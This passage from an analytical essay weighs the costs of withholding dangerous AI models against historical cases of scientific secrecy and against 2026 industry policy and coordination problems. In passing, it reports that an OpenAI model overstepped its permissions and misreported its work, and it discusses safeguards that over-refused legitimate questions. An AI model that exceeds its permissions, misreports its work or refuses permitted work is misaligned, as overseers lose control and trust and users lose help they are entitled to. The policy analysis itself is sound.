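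OpenAI also published a large collection of texts by the full model in May 2019, so anyone could train a detector on them without the weights. In November it released its own detector, based on another company's language model, that recognised the full GPT-2's text about 95% of the time. Cohen's argument was therefore too strong, since building a good detector depended more on having many samples of GPT-2's writing than on having the model. But outsiders relied on OpenAI for those samples. Until November they also couldn't test a detector against a version of OpenAI's full model retrained to evade it, which a determined propagandist might create.

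### Secret patents in the Second World War

No one in the dispute over GPT-2 measured how much research the public lost, but economists have measured this for older cases of secrecy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered kept secret during the Second World War, including applications on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received such an order could not publish or patent the invention, and could go to prison for disclosing it.

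The office lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders together on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and year, and used this variation to check whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

Among firms that had no government research contracts, secrecy did reduce follow-on invention. Later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940, after allowing for class and year. The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make anyone forget the original ideas for good.

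The orders also changed what firms worked on. Those that received many orders in a technical field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts.

Secrecy still achieved its purpose. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Those words became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

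The effect on firms probably doesn't carry over to AI. The Patent Office forced secrecy on inventors and kept many of them from selling their inventions, whereas an AI company chooses to withhold its model and can still use it. The effect on later inventors is more relevant, but it came from secrecy lasting up to five years. If a rival publishes an equivalent AI system within months, outsiders lose much less.

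Gross found no detectable loss of citations for firms with government research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers, so controlled sharing may have prevented the loss. But they also differed from firms without contracts in other ways, such as having the government as a customer, so this is only weak evidence that sharing helped.

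### Scientists cut off in 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Journals from those countries arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues in Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

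The share of citations that went to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85%. Scientists more likely didn't know about the new work than refused to cite the enemy out of patriotism, since citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the opposing side with scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held after controlling for changes that affected particular camps of countries or particular scientific fields, including the war's demands on chemists.

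Output fell most among scientists who lost access to the very best research. Those who had relied on the top 1% lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists of above-average productivity also lost far more than the rest.

An academic who can't see how the leading AI companies build their models is in much the same position as the biochemists. The result for the top 1% suggests that older or weaker models are a poor replacement for the best ones. But withholding a single model would probably reduce outside research by much less than 30%. The biochemists lost most of the new work from several leading scientific countries for years, while AI researchers can still read thousands of papers and download capable open-weight models. The 30% figure is a better estimate of what might happen if all the leading developers stopped publishing at once.

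Both studies count papers, patents and citations, and do not measure whether the missing work would have done good or harm. A 30% fall in vaccine research would be a serious loss, but a government might want the same fall in research on making viruses more contagious.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish research that could both help and harm people. By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus that carried H5N1's surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

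In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams and the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The government would set up a system to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

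Nobody managed to build the system. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu scientists and public health officials, who concluded that it would be hard to build one quickly and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board also gave more weight to the argument that knowing the mutations could help people who watch for dangerous strains in birds.

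*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The researchers extended their pause until January 2013, so it lasted a year instead of two months.

*Science* also published a study in June showing how defenders could use the details. Colin Russell and colleagues compared the mutations with genetic sequences from viruses already circulating. Two of the mutations were common, so some strains might need only three more to spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier and Kawaoka co-wrote the study, so it did not depend on the details being published. But after June, any laboratory that monitored bird flu could look for the same mutations.

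No known attack has used the papers, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because an attacker would also need considerable laboratory skill. The plan to share details only with approved scientists failed largely because the government did not start designing a vetting system until it already needed one. An AI developer that wants to withhold a biological model but still help defenders could run into the same problem.

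### The toxin that antitoxin could stop

In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health described a bacterium from a baby with botulism, a disease that causes paralysis. They reported that the bacterium made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H, and that existing antitoxins did not effectively neutralise it. They published their findings in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, but they and their colleagues withheld the DNA sequence of the toxin's gene and planned to release it once an antitoxin was available.

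Other scientists could not test the claim from the paper alone. They needed the toxin or the sequence to make it. Susan Maslanka and her colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied the strain and reached a different conclusion, reporting in 2015 that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. Existing type A antitoxins, including those in products doctors already used, completely neutralised it.

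The reason for withholding the sequence was therefore mistaken. The secrecy did limited harm, since the toxin was rare and the correction took only about two years, and it would have looked wise if Barash and Arnon had been right about the antitoxins. But it delayed the discovery that they were wrong, because scientists needed the withheld material to check whether the secrecy was necessary.

An AI developer that keeps a model secret because of its own alarming test results creates the same difficulty. If the tests overstate or understate the danger, the people best placed to notice are outside the company and have no access to the model. The CDC could make its correction without first publishing the sequence, so a few qualified laboratories may be enough to catch such an error.

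### Secrecy among safety researchers

Some researchers who study the dangers of AI have withheld their own work. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit working mainly on the theory of safe advanced AI, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that publishing the results might help others build more powerful AI. He also expected researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share.

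Two years later MIRI wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that its senior leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI did not present this as a judgement on secrecy. Outsiders saw too little of the work to tell whether criticism would have exposed the problems sooner, or to know which failed approaches to avoid.

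Secrecy also limited discussion within MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher there, wrote in 2021 that the institute had told her and her colleagues not even to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. This seems a serious drawback for theoretical work, which depends heavily on colleagues finding mistakes.

MIRI may still have been right to keep its ideas secret if publishing them could have sped up the development of dangerous AI. But the public record contains no example of an idea that clearly needed protection, so outsiders also have to take MIRI's word that such ideas existed.

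### How much AI companies publish now

AI companies keep far more secret than MIRI did, much of it for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

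DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. A six-month embargo is mild compared with wartime secrecy, but it is long in a field where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the new rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work. In spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. The figures don't show how much each possible cause contributed to this drop. Zeki's researchers think that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

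The rules may have partly defeated their own purpose if they did drive people away. Sixty percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and some may have taken methods that the embargo was meant to keep from competitors.

Other developers have also become less open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) warned that the criteria had changed between the two years. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle. This third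 edition was still the current one in October 2026.

The fall of 18 points is less precise than it looks, because the criteria changed and several less open companies were added. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies usually publish their models' scores on tests of ability and risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. A model may answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data, so even the published scores are hard to interpret.

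Releasing the weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points. Researchers can use a model's weights to test it, but not to find out what data it was trained on. Training code would help, but very few developers share it, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index.

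### Ways to reduce the cost

The table compares four ways a developer can spare outside researchers some of these losses without releasing a dangerous system to everyone.

| Measure | Checking claims | Studying the danger | Avoiding repeated work | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted researchers | Yes, for those admitted | Yes, for those admitted | A little | For outsiders, if they may publish |
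| Outside evaluators | Yes, as far as their contract allows | A little | No | A little |
| Test results without methods | No | Tells defenders what to prepare for | A little | Some, for the company's staff |
| Sealed papers, published later | Only after publication | Only after publication | Only after publication | Yes, but late |

Access for vetted researchers helps most, but it means giving up full non-release. The added risk can be small. At the invented leak rate of 0.1% per person per year, admitting 20 researchers adds about a 2% chance of a leak each year. They could work on the company's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, which would make the weights harder to take.

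Choosing the researchers well is harder. A company could give access only to people who are likely to agree with it, or require its approval before they publish. Peer reviewers can't make up for the absence of critics the company excluded. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, and the bird flu dispute suggests that governments should set up such a body before a company has a dangerous model to share.

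Outside evaluators need fewer people and can work faster. They can check whether a model does what its developer claims, but they usually answer the questions in their contract. An academic may study something nobody thought to ask about. The developer may also remove details from what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on its research.

Publishing test results without methods is the easiest measure. It can warn defenders, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did, but it offers little protection against error. Barash and Arnon published their results without the sequence, and the mistake about antitoxins went uncorrected until others could examine the toxin.

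A developer can improve on this by publishing how it tests a model while withholding how it builds one. Rivals would learn little about training from a full description of a hacking test, and other researchers could run the same test on public models to see whether it measures what the company claims. This works less well in biology, where the test questions may contain dangerous information.

Scientists can also receive credit for work they keep secret. In early 1941 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the journal *Physical Review* their first reports on the discovery of plutonium and asked it to delay publication. The journal published the reports in 1946 with the original dates of receipt, and Seaborg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. A company could now publish a hash of a withheld paper to prove its date, as Anthropic does for software flaws. But Seaborg waited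 only five years, whereas Ellis died before he received public credit. A young researcher looking for her next job can't use a paper that might never appear, so the company would have to reward her in other ways, such as promotion.

All these measures leave the company to decide what is too dangerous to publish. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that people with a stake in a model could use "alternative release strategies" as a loophole to suppress information about its risks. The institute also worries that rejected research could continue underground without scrutiny, though it thinks this unlikely because most AI researchers need recognised publications for their careers. It recommends that publishers keep a public list of the papers they reject and why. Entries for the most dangerous papers would have to be vague, or attackers could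 learn from them what to look for.

The institute offered no proven case of this abuse, but later reports about DeepMind resemble it. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. Such a paper would not help attackers, so an independent reviewer could easily reject danger as a reason to withhold it. A paper describing a way around a model's safeguards would be harder to judge, because publishing it would both embarrass the company and help attackers.

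## Whether a decision to withhold can be believed and kept

When a company says its own model is too dangerous to release, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious, because the claim brings free publicity and they can't test the model to check it. Even if the claim is true, the company may later change its mind, and other developers with similar models may release theirs.

### Suspicions of marketing

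When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model and spreading fear. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, objected that such language models weren't dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he changed his argument when his own team published a similar model, writing that these models did carry dangers but that researchers needed open access to guard against them.

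Anthropic faced the same suspicion over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Mint points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and defended withholding GPT-2. Anthropic had built and tested Mythos Preview, and it stood to gain if people thought the model was brilliant. The day before the announcement, the company reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

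How much outsiders can learn from a developer's decision to withhold a model depends on how often the developer would withhold a harmless one. Suppose outsiders think a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that its developer would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the developer would withhold a harmless model only 20% of the time, the decision should raise their estimate to 63%. If the developer values publicity so much that it would withhold a harmless model 60% of the time, their estimate should rise only to 36%.

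A company loses revenue when it withholds a model, so it has less reason to raise a false alarm, but it's hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, so the company might not have been able to sell it widely anyway. OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since it had already planned the launch. OpenAI also had little to gain by announcing that the model overstepped its permissions and misreported its work.

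Tests by outsiders are better evidence. The results from AISI and Epoch AI support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but they don't show whether a release would have done more harm than good. AISI could run its tests only because Anthropic gave it access.

Mint also finds the warning more credible because Google, a direct competitor, joined Project Glasswing. Google had little reason to help a rival exaggerate. But Glasswing offered Google a way to find flaws in its web browser and phone operating system, so it might have joined even if it thought Anthropic was overstating the danger. Taken together, the evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though the company could believe its own warning and still profit from it.

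### Revenue, staff and the stock market

The longer a company withholds a model, the more revenue it gives up. In April, Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year, or about $2.5 billion a month. If releasing a withheld model would have raised sales by a hypothetical 10%, withholding it would have cost the company $250 million a month.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, so the companies have no general legal duty to release whatever sells best. But investors may value a company less if it gives up a product, and employees who own shares would then lose money too.

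Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes how the two companies handled this pressure in early September 2026. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos after customers complained about refusals. It said the safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and hacking questions about 60% less often for some users. Some of that reduction may come from more accurate safeguards rather than weaker ones. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and warned other customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

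Employees can push a company towards caution. After OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had already left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Freedman said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment internally.

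A company also has to keep renewing its decision to withhold a model. If it reconsiders every quarter and has a 5% chance of reversing the decision each time, the chance that it is still withholding the model after five years is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### Promises that companies changed

Anthropic's best-known promise to hold back lasted less than two and a half years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI.

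Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

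PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a better argument against pausing training than against withholding a finished model. A company that withholds one model can still study it and train others, so it mainly loses revenue.

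Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does add a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. But according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, so it was still willing to restrict a model without the pledge. But outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it will do so.

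Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change. While clauses like it remain, one developer's careless release can lead others to relax their safeguards.

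### The unilateralist's curse

If several developers have the same dangerous model, all of them have to withhold it. With N developers who each have an independent chance p of releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For ten developers with a 10% chance each, this is 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that someone in a group can take a harmful action even if nobody is greedy or reckless. In its model, everyone wants only the common good, but each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random error. The most optimistic person acts, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to be wrong.

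Suppose releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the developers' errors in estimating that value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly judge the release worthwhile 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

Sharing evidence can greatly reduce this risk. If the ten developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a mistaken release would be below 0.1%, because their individual errors would mostly cancel out. Averaging would not remove an error they all share, such as a flaw in a test that everyone uses. If a shared error accounted for half the variance in each estimate, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 9% even with pooling.

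Developers' decisions may also be linked because they face the same market. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2.5% chance of releasing the model in a calm market and a 40% chance in a fierce race, and that a race happens one time in five. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one release is 38%, compared with 65% if they decided independently. If all ten always decided alike, it would be 10%. However, linked decisions also make it more likely that several developers release at once.

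A developer that can't consult other developers can require stronger evidence before it acts. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a person deciding alone should act if the estimated value of acting is above zero. With two people, each should act only if the estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. A group can also vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

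Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history does not clearly favour deferring to the majority of one's peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their conclusion. In AI, the case against deferring is stronger for an employee who reveals that a dangerous system exists than for one who publishes its weights, because the public may need the warning, while nobody can recall the weights if the employee turns out to be wrong.

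### A game between two developers

Commercial developers also care about their profits. Suppose developers A and B have the same dangerous model. The table shows A's payoff followed by B's, in invented units that combine profit, reputation and the harm each would suffer from misuse.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds the model, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by releasing, so it has no reason to release. The same is true of B, which makes mutual withholding stable. But if B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding, so mutual release is stable too.

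A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will withhold with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from withholding and 1 + q from releasing, so it should withhold only if q is above one half. Two developers may both release because neither trusts the other to withhold, even if both would prefer to withhold.

The situation is worse if a developer can earn 4 by being the only one to release. Each developer then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 1 instead of the 3 they would each have earned if both had withheld.

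An agreement can still survive if the developers make this choice repeatedly and can see what the other does. Suppose they decide every quarter, and each withholds only as long as it sees the other withholding. A developer that cheats gets 4 a quarter until it is caught and 1 a quarter afterwards. If each developer values each quarter at 70% of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off if it would be caught within nine months, but better off if detection takes a year.

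A public release is obvious immediately, but a developer could secretly sell the model to a government or a few customers. A breach of an agreement not to train a certain kind of model would be even harder to detect. Developers therefore need some way to inspect each other, or inspectors they all trust.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Developers often defend a release by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. Their advice makes sense because the prediction can be self-fulfilling. If ten developers each release a model because they expect another to do so, their own releases make the prediction true.

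If both developers in the game follow this rule, each gets a payoff of 3, but a developer that follows it alone still gets 0. The rule also doesn't change how much harm withholding prevents. If an equivalent model will be available next month, withholding delays attackers by only a month. The rule is therefore a better guide for people writing an industry standard or a law than for a developer with strong evidence of an imminent release elsewhere.

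### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

The best historical test of collective withholding comes from nuclear physics. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs it from the physicists' papers and later interviews.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In January 1939, he learned that scientists had split uranium atoms, a process called fission. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that caution meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work.

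On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing team in Paris. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He told Joliot that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

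The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. In March, just after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publishing their papers. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, Denmark's most eminent physicist, went along although he doubted that the work could be kept secret.

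Joliot refused to join the agreement to withhold results. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to one letter that an American journal had published before all the Americans joined. According to Weart, the French team refused because it believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and wanted to be first so that it could get money for nuclear power. Weart also cites a press report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the team's main result.

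The French also didn't believe that everyone would keep the agreement, which as far as they knew came from two refugees with little standing. In the game's terms, their estimate of q was too low. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the agreement more plausible.

The Columbia group then gave up and published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

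Secrecy worked better the following year. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also had Albert Einstein warn the American government that the paper would appear if the government took no interest in the work. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay another paper. Turner had not realised that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

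In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same route because they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Other scientists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

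By then German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, so American physicists were more willing to accept censorship. Breit also needed only a few editors to cooperate, since nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. No editor has similar control over AI, because a company can publish a model on its own website.

### The graphite measurement

One result that American physicists withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the group, eventually persuaded him to agree.

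In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher figure. The German project dropped graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart therefore thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also holds that Bothe's error led the Germans to abandon graphite.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They used modern data to correct the wartime measurements of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons.

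| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

Bothe's figure for neutron absorption in pure carbon was far too high, but his graphite was unsuitable because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. In February 1942 the German army's review took it into account and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for their graphite, in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke and needed its remaining coke for steel.

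If Park and colleagues are right, the American figure would have shown the Germans sooner that their graphite was impure, but it would not have given them better graphite. The secrecy was still reasonable, because nobody at Columbia could have known how short of materials Germany would be. But it also kept useful information from America's future allies. British researchers also thought carbon was an unlikely choice, and the published figure might have changed their minds.

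### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, who had inferred the American project from the absence of fission papers in the journals, wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet leadership did nothing with the report at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived.

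Soviet physicists had also learned from work published before the censorship. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had wondered whether to publish a paper on how to calculate how much material an explosive chain reaction needs, but he did. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms.

### Common limits in late 2026

Several existing proposals and rules might lead AI developers to withhold a dangerous capability together. They differ mainly in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

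| Measure | What it asks for | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | Outside evaluators inside companies, and a common pace | Criticism |
| Pachocki's proposal | Agreed limits on how capable models may become | Nothing yet specified |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Criticism |
| EU AI Act | Restriction or recall, if the European Commission requires it | Fines |

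Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could do the inspection the two-developer game requires, as long as they can tell other developers about a breach. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest a company may not allow this. Evaluators also can't stop a release unless the company or a government gives them that power.

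In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits that would depend partly on perplexity, a number that an inspector could check more easily than a company's opinion that a model is dangerous. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, so they would probably need a government to approve or impose the limits.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors might find that a company had broken its own rules, but the government can't use the accord to block a release or punish the company. The accord also doesn't cover the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

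Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

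The Commission can use this power against a developer that releases a model others are withholding, but only in the European market. An order would work well against a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can block European customers, but a recall of open weights would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

The American government can also force a company to withhold a model. It did this in June 2026 with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but lifted them within weeks.
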